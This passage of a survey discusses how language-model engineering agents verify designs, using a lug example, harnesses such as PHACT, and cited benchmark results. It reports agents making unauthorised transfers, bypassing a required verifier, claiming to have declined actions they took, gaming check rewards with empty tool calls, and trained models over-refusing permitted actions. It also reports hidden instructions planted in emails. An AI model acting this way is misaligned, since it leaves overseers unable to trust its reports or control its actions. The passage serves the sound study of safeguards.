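A simulator for training is harder to supply, but possible. A program could draw a load from a chosen range, write it into a set of design documents with occasional mistakes, and return stress results for whatever the agent analyses. Because the program created the uncertainty, it could calculate the correct chance that a lug is too weak. The RoboQuest result is encouraging because training helped even though those tasks had no exact posterior. But the simulator's designers would have to guess how often mistakes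 occur in real projects, and an agent trained where one load in 20 is wrong could learn to check far more often than it should.

The simulator's calculation is available only during training. In real projects, the agent has to rely on its own estimate of what it knows, as do agents trained by the other two methods.

### Whether confidence survives a new design

That estimate tends to be too high on hard problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. On questions about water science and engineering, *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) measured DeepSeek's average confidence as 4.64 out of 5 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones. Models are also overconfident in numerical estimates, which are closer to the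 load on a lug. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that they were 99% sure contained the true value, and the ranges contained it 65% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues restored the 99% by adjusting the ranges, but such corrections lose some of their effect when the inputs change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on ordinary text, then tested it on the same text in capitals. It gave 63% of the improvement that a correction fitted to the capitalised text would have given. Training a model for calibration has similar limits. *CALIBER* (2026) improved confidence on two unfamiliar sets of questions after training on mathematics, but noticeable errors remained. A new alloy or a carbon-fibre spar is a bigger change for a design agent than capital letters, so a correction may lose more of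 its effect there.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on medical questions. The model could answer alone or with documents from a search. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Questions | Right without documents | Right with documents | Right answer had higher confidence |
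|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 78% |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 89% |
| Specialist | 14.8% | 26.0% | 51% |

The model's confidence was useless on the questions where searching helped most, although it was informative where searching made little difference. Five ways of measuring confidence failed on the specialist questions, and so did five attempts to correct it. Searching every time gave the best result.

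This was a severe test because guessing would get 10% of the specialist questions right, so the model knew little that its confidence could reflect. The model in the lug example, by contrast, is nearly always right. She and colleagues also tested five much larger models, which got 31% to 58% of a sample of these questions right. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the figure in the last column fell from 87% on the licensing exam to 61% on the specialist questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, it was already close to 50% on the exam, so the difficulty of the questions cannot be the main reason their confidence failed.

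Uncertainty estimates can remain accurate outside familiar conditions. *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification* (Davis and Renganathan, 2026) describes a statistical model of an aircraft's aerodynamics, trained on many quick calculations and corrected with a few measurements. Between 94.2% and 95.8% of its predictions fell inside the published 95% intervals, including for inputs outside the range of the data. But a statistical model built for one kind of quantity is much narrower than a language model, and new inputs are a smaller change than a new type of structure.

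*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) shows how a team could test uncertainty estimates on designs that differ more from the training data. Its programs learn to imitate computationally demanding simulations, in this case of the air flowing over cars. The researchers trained them only on cars with sloping rears, corrected the uncertainty estimates using 100 more cars of that type, and applied the same correction to saloons and estates. A standard program without uncertainty estimates had an average drag error of 4.4% on the familiar shape and 9.7% on estates. One of the methods gave its highest uncertainty around the rear of the estates, where the shape had changed. The researchers warn that this is not guaranteed, because a program may represent an unfamiliar shape as if it were a familiar one. They therefore compare the growth in uncertainty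 with the growth in error, since uncertainty that rises by only a fifth when the error doubles is too weak a warning.

A team could test a design agent the same way, by leaving every lug on a carbon-fibre spar out of the correction and measuring the agent's confidence on those lugs. A few hundred cases would be enough for decisions like the test rig, where the break-even error rate is 56%, but too few to confirm an error rate below the 0.0028% in the fleet example. For a new kind of critical part, the agent should therefore run the analysis however confident it is.

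### When rewarding checks produces empty ones

If a developer rewards an agent for making checks, the agent can earn the reward with uninformative checks, such as running the same stress analysis twice or applying a load so small that any lug would pass. Kim and colleagues' bonus for using the zoom tool had a mild form of this problem.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case with chemistry tools. One version of the reward gave credit for every necessary call and did not penalize extra ones. The agent averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it reached its call limit without giving an answer. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls fixed this.

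Rewards can also discourage tool use. The first reward in *S1-VL* (2026) gave a perfect tool score for making no calls, and the model stopped using tools. The developers then added a bonus for making at least one call and reduced the score for calls after the first. This ended the collapse in tool use, but the model gets the bonus for any call, useful or not.

Penalising only unnecessary calls avoids rewarding empty ones, but it requires a way to decide which calls are unnecessary. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a language model to judge this and deducts 0.5 points for each unnecessary call. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. By that standard, a stress analysis of an ordinary lug is unnecessary, because a competent model would nearly always choose a good thickness without one.

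In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether an agent uses what a tool returns. They describe "tool-call hacking", in which an agent gets a high reward by making calls that have no effect on its reasoning. Their research agent must label the results of each search as helpful or unhelpful and cite the passages it relied on. During training, a program replaces the cited passages with irrelevant text and measures how likely the agent is to label the altered results helpful. The agent gets a higher reward if that probability falls. If the agent had labelled the original results unhelpful, the program instead inserts a relevant-looking passage, and the probability should rise.

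On one set of questions, another language model judged 67.2% of the trained agent's answers correct, compared with 61.7% for an agent with the same tools and ordinary rewards. The method combined several rewards, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from changing the evidence. Ma and colleagues left out calculation tools, arguing that the effect of these tools on the answer is easy to see. But an engineering agent can still ignore a calculation. A similar test could change the stress result from a pass to a failure and check whether the agent still commits to the 10 mm lug. This would not penalise checks that confirm a sound design, because it measures whether a different result would have changed the agent's decision.

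Even with a well-designed process reward, an agent can still make some useless checks. After narrowing the possibilities to one answer, Sin and colleagues' trained agent often took another step to test it. When the answer was wrong, the agent repeated it after the test in 66% of cases. The researchers tried having the teacher reject steps that added no evidence. The share of steps that added evidence rose from 21.2% to 28.0% in the training games but barely changed on the other two benchmarks.

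Planted faults suggest a more direct score, which none of these papers tested. After the agent sets up an analysis, the training program could run the same set-up on copies of the lug with known faults. The share of faults that change the verdict is an estimate of d, the chance that the check catches an error. The program could then score the check as

e × d × L − c

In the fleet example, with an error rate of 0.1% and a d of 90%, a proper analysis scores $1.75 million even if the lug turns out to be sound. An analysis that applies a load too small to break anything has a d of zero and scores −$50,000. So does an identical second run, if the program counts only faults that earlier checks missed. A fault in the load would count as caught only if the agent took the load from a source other than its own notes.

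## Compulsory checks and checks that mislead

Training can make a model more likely to run a check, and a harness can make the check compulsory. For example, a program can block the release of a lug's drawing until the lug passes a stress analysis, however confident the model is. But such a program enforces only the checks that somebody wrote into it, and a check can give a wrong result or test the wrong thing.

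### A harness that refuses uncertified designs

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, built a harness of this kind called PHACT. It runs what they call a propose–certify loop:

1. A user states a goal in ordinary language, such as an electrical filter with a certain cutoff frequency.
2. The language model proposes a complete design and submits it to an engine, a conventional program that contains the governing equations.
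3. The engine calculates whether the design satisfies them. If it doesn't, the engine returns the law that the design breaks, the value it needed and the value it reached.
4. The model revises the design and submits it again.

The loop can end in one of three verdicts. "Certified" means that the design satisfies the equations. The model cannot issue a certificate. "Impossible" means that several different attempts failed for the same physical reason. "Unknown" means that the goal lies outside what the engine can calculate.

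Vyas and Stoev tested the loop on drone rotors, DNA strands, pairs of orbiting stars or black holes, electrical filters and drug particles, with ten achievable goals and five impossible ones in each field. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid designs for 26 of the 50 achievable goals without the engine. With the engine, it obtained certificates for 44, usually after one or two submissions. None of the other six attempts produced a false certificate. Two timed out, three stalled without a verdict, and in one the model wrongly declared the goal impossible.

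Some of the benefit on the impossible goals came from letting the model decline. When the model had to answer without the engine, it gave a design that passed the engine's check for 7 of the 25, although no design could meet those goals as stated. When the prompt allowed it to answer "impossible", that number fell to 2, but the model also answered "impossible" for 4 goals it could have met.

The tests are small and use simple physics. Vyas and Stoev wrote all the goals, and they work for the company that funded the study and offers a product based on the method. A short program with no language model also met all 14 targets they tried for filters and orbiting pairs, so in those fields the model mainly turned a written request into a calculation. Weaker models got less from the loop. Llama 3.3 70B earned 33 certificates, and a much smaller Llama model, tested only on the impossible goals,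 never reached a verdict.

### How the wrong design can get a certificate

One impossible goal was to verify that two orbiting objects, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 times that of the Sun, had a "chirp mass" (a quantity calculated from the two masses) of 50. The true value is 28.1. One version of the checker let the model submit both the masses and the claimed result, so the model could submit a different pair of masses whose chirp mass was 50. The checker would then correctly confirm the arithmetic, but for a different system from the one specified in the goal.

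The same thing can happen to the lug. Suppose it is 60 mm wide with a 20 mm hole, the load is 150 kN, and the average stress must stay below 330 MPa.

| Thickness | Load given to the checker | Average stress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mm | 150 kN | 312.5 MPa | Passes |
| 10 mm | 150 kN | 375 MPa | Fails |
| 10 mm | 125 kN, supplied by the agent | 312.5 MPa | Passes wrongly |

The calculation in the last row contains no mistake. The agent could have used the lower load without intending to cheat, for example by copying it from an old note.

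PHACT addresses this problem by sorting the quantities by who may set them. The harness reads the fixed quantities from the goal. The model cannot change them and chooses only the design variables. The engine then calculates the result from both. For the lug, the harness would read the load and the allowable stress from the project's records, the agent would choose the thickness, and the engine would calculate the stress.

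The checker that accepted the model's figures issued false certificates in 10 of 15 trials, which covered three astrophysics goals run five times each. With more randomness in the model's choices, it did so in 6 of 15. The version that calculated the result itself issued none in 80 trials, which covered all five fields, two models and a bug that Vyas and Stoev deliberately put into the engine. By the formula for clean records, 80 trials alone would still be consistent with a false-certificate rate of almost 4%. The checker's design is a stronger argument for its reliability, because the model has no way to enter a different mass.

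That argument rules out only one kind of error. If the project's records contain the wrong load, the harness will certify the lug for that wrong load. A certificate also means only that a design satisfies the engine's equations. Vyas and Stoev describe a drug mixture that satisfies the standard theory of how particles clump together but fails in the laboratory because the theory leaves out forces from the surrounding water. Similarly, an engine that used only the average-stress formula would miss the peak stress at the edge of the lug's hole.

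A harness for design work would also need two protections that PHACT's tests did not cover. It should tie each certificate to one version of the drawing, so the agent cannot certify the 12 mm lug and then release the 10 mm one. It should also take the part's severity level from the project's parts list, because an agent that could classify a wing fitting as a cabin bracket could avoid the check without breaking any rule.

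### Written instructions to verify

A team could instead write "verify before you act" in the agent's instructions, which takes a minute and needs no engine. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of office-style tasks they built in simulated software. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as contradictory records or a missing tool, that should make the agent stop or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

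The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models did best when the task required a tool they did not have, passing 67% of those pairs on average. Even so, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each noted that a required verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verifier by using another tool. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low and the software enforced that limit.

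In the tasks where the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools, 74% of the failures came after the relevant result had already appeared, so most failures did not come from overlooking the problem. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined. A harness should therefore use its own log of tool calls, not the agent's summary, as evidence of a check.

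Liu and colleagues also gave agents a strict instruction to verify the request before acting, never substitute another tool for a required one, and never present unverified results as complete. The share of pairs passed rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are large gains for one paragraph of text, so the instruction is worth including. But the researchers wrote it knowing exactly what the test contained, and both models still failed more than a third of the pairs. Gemini also wrongly held back about twice as often, and Claude Opus 4.7, already cautious, became too cautious.

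### Training on the gate's decisions

Each time a gate blocks an action, it records what the model did wrong. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used these records to train the model behind the gate. The gate was a fixed program made from a written policy. One of its banking rules blocks payments to anyone who is neither named by the user nor listed in the account's history. In the tests, emails and other documents contained hidden instructions meant to make the agent break such rules.

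A small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task several times, and the gate's program graded every action. Yu first trained the model to imitate successful attempts that broke no rule. Yu then used 113 pairs, each with one compliant and one rule-breaking attempt at the same task, to train the model to prefer the compliant one. Yu cut off each rule-breaking attempt right after the forbidden action so that training would discourage that action in particular.

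On new tasks with the gate switched off, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. The rate of successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose slightly. Most of the improvement came from the choice of bad examples.

| Bad examples used in training | Share that broke a rule | Runs with a violation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts without violations | 0% | 31.9% |
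| Any failed attempts | 55% | 20.2% |
| Attempts that the gate would have blocked | 100% | 10.3% |

This method avoids the problem that failures are rare, because a gate would flag every attempt to release an unanalyzed lug, whether or not the lug was sound.

The model partly learned to avoid the guarded actions altogether, which is a problem for design work. Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, and success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something fell from 64.3% to zero. A design agent trained this way might avoid failing the gate by no longer proposing lighter lugs, which would make it useless for saving weight. Yu concluded that training needs examples of each guarded action in both permitted and forbidden situations, but found that even this was not always enough.

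The gate's own mistakes can also enter the training data. Of 71 successful training runs that broke a rule, 26 did so because the gate blocked the action the user had requested. Yu recommends first replaying an untrained model's runs through the gate to look for legitimate actions that it blocks.

### Whether enforcement makes training unnecessary

Training adds little safety when the harness can require the check. Suppose a trained agent skips the stress analysis on only 1% of fleet-critical parts. When the model's error rate is 0.1%, the analysis prevents an average loss of $1.8 million per part, so skipping it 1% of the time still costs an average of $18,000 per part. A harness rule that requires the analysis removes that loss at almost no cost. The rule also still applies when the team replaces the model, whereas the new model may not reliably run the analysis on its own.

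Experiments on other parts of the harness support this last point. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) compared tool interfaces using the same tasks and faults. Saving an interrupted job's progress outside the model's control let agents from all three model families recover reliably. Giving agents a way to verify the outcome reduced false reports of finished work by 27.8 percentage points on average, but the benefit varied widely between models because each still had to use the evidence well.

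Training is still useful when a gate is in place. When Yu left the gate on, it intervened in 8.8% of the trained model's runs, compared with 39.2% before training. An engineering agent that expects to need an analysis can schedule it early, while one that learns this only when the gate intervenes may have to redo work it did without the analysis. Yu recommends keeping the gate after training because the trained model still attempts some forbidden actions.

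The stronger argument for training is that it could lead an agent to run checks that nobody listed. A harness might require a stress analysis for every wing lug but have no rule for checking whether an aluminium lug and a carbon-fibre spar expand differently when they warm up. An agent in the habit of looking for ways a design could fail might test for that. It might also choose a more informative check than the compulsory one, such as looking for a second source for the load figure when that figure is in doubt.

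Only modest evidence suggests that a trained habit extends this far. Yu trained one copy of the model on banking and travel tasks and tested it on office tasks, which had their own rules. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7% of runs. But most of the improvement involved tools that the office tasks shared with the travel tasks. For deleting files, an action found only in the office tasks, violations rose from 3.9% to 8.3%.

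A trained habit of checking also gives no guarantee, and a team cannot easily measure how well it covers situations the team has not imagined. For a critical part, it makes sense to enforce every check that someone can specify and to train the agent to make the rest. When the agent or an engineer discovers a new way for a part to fail, the team can add a rule for it, so the habit has less to cover over time.

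An agent can satisfy a rule that requires a check by running one that could never have failed. Fixing the load and the pass mark in the harness prevents the simplest versions of this. But in a finite-element analysis, the agent also chooses how the lug is supported and how fine the mesh is, and either choice can hide a high stress. A rule that requires "a passing analysis" must also specify these settings or have someone else review them.

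### When the tool is wrong

Whether the result of a check helps an agent, as everything so far assumes, depends on what the agent does when the result is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. The researchers secretly replaced the true answer in the search results with a plausible wrong one, put a false claim in each summary, and changed the numbers that the code produced.

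| Tool | Final answers that used the altered content | The same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying because in those cases the tool made the model do worse. Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. The researchers also ran a smaller search test on four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. These models used the altered answer about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time when they had known the right one.

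The code results are the closest to an engineering calculation. The problems were single pieces of arithmetic, and most models could solve more than 80% of them unaided. The altered results were wrong by 1% to 100%, and half of them also had the wrong sign. When the errors were 101% to 10,000%, models still reported the altered number 24.5% of the time. An engineer would probably notice a stress 50 times too high, but a result that is 20% too low looks ordinary and would change whether the lug passes.

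Many agents had detected that something was wrong. Two Qwen models wrote out their full reasoning. In the code runs where they gave the altered answer, that reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and the correct value at least 64%. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that used altered content included a warning to the user. A warning would be the most valuable output for a design team, since a person could then investigate the disagreement.

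Yang and colleagues tried several instructions on six of the models. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is how often the models used altered content, and the second is their accuracy when the tool worked properly.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4%, 94.2% | 39.0%, 68.1% | 40.2%, 99.8% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6%, 90.9% | 29.3%, 63.7% | 31.2%, 100.0% |
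| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0%, 94.2% | 35.2%, 69.9% | 30.4%, 99.9% |

Asking for verification helped a little and did not reduce accuracy. Comparing results with the model's own knowledge helped more with search and summaries but also led models to reject correct information. Training did not do much better. The best result came from training on pairs of responses to the same altered search result, which cut one model's use of altered answers by 4.7 percentage points but lowered its accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points. Rewarding right answers with GRPO made two of three models slightly more likely to use altered answers.

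Verification may have helped so little partly because the models had only the faulty tool to verify with. In the code test, repeating a calculation would have given the same wrong number, but running a sum with a known answer would have exposed the fault. A design agent can do the equivalent by first analysing a lug that a laboratory has already broken and comparing the predicted strength with the measured one. The harness could require this before it accepts any result from a new or updated program.

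### Neither obeying the result nor overruling it

An agent should not respond to these findings by trusting itself over its tools. The stress analysis is worth buying precisely because it will sometimes contradict a confident model. Suppose the model is wrong about 0.1% of lugs, and the analysis catches 90% of weak lugs and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. If the analysis reports a failure, the chance that the lug really is too weak is

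(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

A model that overruled the alarm would therefore be right about 98% of the time, but with $2 billion at stake, overruling it would still carry an expected loss of about $35 million. Accepting the alarm without question would usually mean redesigning a sound lug. A second, independent analysis costs $50,000 and is better than either option.

A pass is not final either, because at these stakes a second independent check is still worth buying.

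### Deferring to a learned predictor

Learned predictors that replace slow simulations are less accurate on unfamiliar designs, as Tangsali and colleagues found with cars. To use such a predictor safely, an agent has to recognise when not to rely on its output.

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) let language models consult a graph neural network, a program that learns from items and the links between them, before naming the subject of a research paper. The network predicted the subject from the paper's text and citations. The largest agent, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the network's answer 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of the papers linked to it. It followed the network even when most of the linked papers had other subjects and the network was right only about 30% of the time.

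The tool could also return a score intended to flag papers on which the network was likely to be wrong. The agent had enough budget for six calls, but in 83% of cases it made one, read the predicted subject and stopped. A design agent could ignore a predictor's uncertainty estimate in the same way, even if the estimate is well calibrated. A harness can prevent this by withholding any prediction whose uncertainty is above a limit and running the full simulation instead.

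Agreement with the network rose from about 60% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and Vemuri concluded that more capable models defer more. However, all of these models are small and fairly old, and they were instructed to consult the tools, so agreement may have risen partly because the larger ones followed instructions better. Yang and colleagues saw the opposite tendency with larger models on most of their tests, so the trend may not continue.

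Deferring is also sensible when the agent has no better information. Without any tool, the 7-billion-parameter model was right on 16% to 42% of papers, less often than the network in every group. A selector that always picked the best answer for each paper from agents with different tools would have beaten the deferring agent by 12 to 22 percentage points. But part of that gap came from a lookup of neighbouring papers' subjects, which the deferring agent did not have.

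Wang and Vemuri could not build a good selector either. A simple rule for switching between the network and the lookup raised accuracy from 71% to 83% on papers that resembled their neighbours, but lowered it on the others and did not improve it overall. They estimated that using the usual signs of uncertainty, including the network's confidence, could recover at most a third of the possible gain. This is a reason to validate the predictor on similar designs before using it for a critical part, as tool qualification would require, rather than rely on the agent to spot the predictor's mistakes.

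### Asking how a design could be wrong

An agent that looks for reasons to approve a design will usually find some. The 10 mm lug has the right alloy, its drawing is complete, and its stress is acceptable at the load in the agent's notes. All of these can be true of a lug that is too weak because the load has changed. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, designed a procedure called BlackSwan that makes the agent look for evidence against its own action. Before any action that would change something, the agent goes through three stages:

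- **Expect.** It states what the action should achieve.
- **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each one to a particular value in the proposed action. It may not gather new evidence yet.
- **Test.** It investigates every suspicion with actions that only read information, and marks each as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved.

One confirmed suspicion is enough to stop the action, and the agent then drafts a replacement. For the lug, the agent might suspect that a later document has revised the load, that the load pulls at an angle, and that the supplier has changed the alloy, and it would have to look into all three.

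Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer tasks such as splitting a bill among the people at a dinner. Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% of the harder tasks without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best competing method, which looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met, reached 69.8% according to its developers and 63.5% when Oh and colleagues rebuilt it.

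A separate comparison with the model's extended reasoning switched off shows which part of the procedure matters.

| What the agent looks for | List written before testing | No list written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions that must hold | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong made almost no difference unless the agent wrote down its suspicions before testing. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that forms suspicions while testing tends to raise only those it expects to settle easily. Scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data for a similar reason. A harness could block analyses until the agent has filed its list and withhold the design until every item has a result, but it could not check whether the suspicions were any good.

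The procedure needs changes before it would suit an aircraft part. BlackSwan lets an action go ahead with a suspicion unresolved, which is reasonable for a phone app but not for a doubt that only a structural test could settle. An engineering version should pass such a doubt to a person. Reading a record in AppWorld also takes almost no time, whereas testing a suspicion about a lug could take a laboratory several weeks. The agent would have to apply the break-even rule to each suspicion, looking up the latest load document every time but ordering a joint test only when the doubt and the stakes justify it. Even in the simulated tasks, on three of the four models tested, BlackSwan used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computation as an agent without verification.

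As in self-review, the model can miss a danger it knows nothing about, but here new evidence confirms or rules out the dangers it does suspect. A different model or an engineer could add other dangers to check.

The hardest errors to catch were required changes that the agent never proposed, because a check that begins with a proposed action cannot detect a missing one. These omissions were the most common mistakes for every agent in the AppWorld tests. BlackSwan caught some of them when the agent tried to declare the task finished, since that declaration is itself an action that can be checked. It still left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for the competing method. In the lug example, the agent might thin the lug correctly but fail to resize the bolts. A harness can catch that omission only if its final gate lists everything that has to change when the lug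 changes.

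## What engineering agents do with simulators

An engineering agent usually needs a simulator to test a suspicion about a design. Researchers have connected language models to simulators of rockets, stents, castings and heat shields. In most of these systems, the software simulates every proposal automatically, so the agent does not decide whether to check. The results instead show how well models use simulations and how far engineers can trust a design that scores well in one.

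### A small model trained against a rocket simulator

Early results were modest. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) set 101 design tasks from nine fields and used simulations to judge many of the answers. The best model, o3, met all the requirements in 34% of attempts.

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested whether models could improve a design using simulation results. Its benchmark, RocketBench, uses RocketPy, a program that has predicted the peak altitude of real rockets to within 2%. A model chooses the motor, dimensions, materials, fins and parachutes. RocketPy simulates the flight, and the model tries again with its earlier designs and their results in the prompt. The two tasks were to reach an altitude of 3,048 m and to land near a point 5.65 km away. For comparison, a person with several years' experience in university rocketry competitions had ten attempts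 at each task with the same tools.

| Designer | Best altitude score out of 100 | Best landing score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Claude 3.7, with feedback | 75.7 | About 69 |
| o1, with feedback | About 69 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after training | 80.0 | 95.6 |

Claude's first altitude design scored 63, compared with the expert's 44. The expert then improved faster and reached 76.6 on the fifth attempt, while Claude levelled off just below that over 30 attempts. Feedback still helped the models. Claude's best altitude score was 69.7 from ten separate designs and 74.8 when it could see its earlier results.

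Simonds then trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, using GRPO with the simulator's score as the reward. After about 3,000 simulations, it had beaten the expert's best score on both tasks, and one of its rockets landed 12 m from the target. This comparison favours the trained model, because its best score came from thousands of designs and the expert's came from ten. However, even the model's average score on the landing task reached about 94, above the expert's best.

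The scoring gave little weight to safety. In the altitude task, a rocket that broke lost only 10 of the 100 points for the failure itself, so training could favour a rocket that broke over one that stayed intact if it gained more than 10 points elsewhere.

### Whether the model learned to use the simulator

The experiment does not establish Simonds's conclusion that training had overcome the models' difficulty in revising designs after feedback. During training, the model wrote each design from a standard prompt, and the simulator only scored it. The model never had to read a result and revise the design, and Simonds does not report testing whether it could do so after training.

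More probably, the model learned which designs score well in RocketPy and so needed the simulator less. The database agent that Jiang and colleagues trained did something similar when it stopped running queries. Such learning is useful when a team solves the same problem repeatedly. But Simonds reports results only for the two tasks used in training, so a different target or wind might require more training. For an airliner wing, 3,000 steady CFD runs at 32,000 core-hours each would take 96 million core-hours. The model would also learn any mistakes in the simulator that raised its score.

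To test whether a model uses simulation results, researchers can change the results and see whether its next design changes too. A 2026 study of stents included such a test.

### A stent redesigned in fifteen simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel open. A balloon expands this type of stent by bending its zigzag struts at 60 turning points, called crowns. Magnesium alloys tolerate less stretching than the metals in permanent stents, so the strain in the crowns largely determines whether the stent is damaged.

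The agent had to lower the level of strain that only the worst tenth of the crowns exceeded. The stent also had to stay as wide inside, shorten no more as it expanded and use no more metal. The agent could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model and had fifteen simulations, including one of the original design. Each took about two hours. The work proceeded in rounds:

1. The agent studied the strain in every crown, using its own analysis code if it wished.
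2. It wrote up to three new designs and predicted their results.
3. A free check built each shape and tested it against the geometric rules.
4. A separate program simulated and scored the designs that passed.

In its main run, the agent lowered the strain measure by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. The run took 35 hours, and its model calls cost $19.44. Rebuilding nearly identical designs changed the measure by at most 0.003, so the improvement was far larger than the noise.

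The agent gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so it could describe most of its designs with 27 to 40 numbers instead of adjusting 1,650 values one at a time. Three-quarters of the improvement came in the first round, and the last two rounds made only small corrections. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, lowered the strain by 10% from the same starting design and then stopped improving. When it started from a design the model had proposed in a single call, the total reduction was 20%. Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might get more from Tosca with a different set-up. They also ran the finished system only once on the stent, so nobody knows how much its results vary.

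To test whether the agent used the simulation results, the researchers replayed the run up to a chosen round and swapped the results between similar crowns. After the first round, the agent made 18 predictions about which crowns would be the most strained in its next designs. With the swapped results, 14 of the predictions were for crowns among the five that those results showed as worst, and only one was for a crown among the five that really were. With the true results, 12 of the 18 were for crowns among the real worst five. In a later round, the agent aimed its changes at the most strained crowns when it had the true results, but not when it had the swapped ones.

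The agent therefore used the simulations, although its first idea came mainly from prior knowledge. When the researchers left out the crown-by-crown results, the agent proposed the same kind of change, but about half as large. The agent also accepted plausible false results, as models did in the experiments on unreliable tools. The test was small, with two continuations for each version of the results.

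### A simulation the agent never saw

The two-hour simulation left out two important effects, crimping and the accumulation of damage in the metal. Before a stent enters the body, a machine crimps it onto the balloon, which bends the crowns the opposite way from expansion. An independent model by other researchers includes both effects, and the agent never had access to it. Starostina and colleagues used this model to test a design from the pilot sessions in which they had developed the system.

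| Measure | Agent's pilot design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Strain measure in the two-hour simulation | 25% lower |
| The same measure in the fuller simulation | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown in the fuller simulation | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst point | 63% lower |
| Share of metal past the damage threshold | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed to crimp the stent | About 16% higher |

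The improvement also appeared in the fuller simulation, but was little more than half as large. That simulation also showed drawbacks that the agent had no reason to avoid. More of the metal passed the damage threshold, and the tips of facing crowns touched when the stent was fully crimped.

The most important step in the study for safety was running the agent's design through a fuller simulation. The agent had selected its designs because they scored well in the two-hour simulation, so those scores were partly a product of the selection. The fuller simulation played no part in choosing the design and covered two ways it could fail that the shorter one left out. It took 39 hours, longer than all fifteen of the shorter simulations together.

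The researchers did not test the best design from the main run in the fuller simulation, so its 32% improvement has not been independently confirmed. The fuller simulation also used a different magnesium alloy, which makes the two percentages harder to compare. And it could share errors with the first simulation that only a test on a real stent would reveal.

### How a search finds a simulator's errors

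The best score found in a search tends to be too good, even if the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose its stress predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, and a team uses it to choose the least stressed of many lugs that are actually equally strong. The team will pick the lug whose stress the simulator underestimates most. With 15 lugs, the predicted stress for that lug will be about 9% too low on average. With 3,000 lugs, it will be about 18% too low, an error nearly as large as the stress increase from thinning the lug from 12 mm to 10 mm.

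The effect is usually smaller because real designs differ in strength and similar designs often share errors. If a second simulator's errors were independent of the first's, its error on the winning lug would average zero.

Searches can also exploit consistent errors, as Tosca's run on the original stent shows. Tosca's target was the highest stress on the surfaces it could move, which it cut by 39% by the end of the run. Meanwhile, strain built up in small patches that the set-up did not let Tosca reshape. The worst point stretched about 2.7 times as far as the material data covered. Beyond that data, the simulator kept the stress constant however far the metal stretched, so a stress target could not capture the problem. The patches were also outside the area Tosca was measuring. Its score kept improving, while the strain measure for the crowns rose and then stayed above its earlier lowest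 value.

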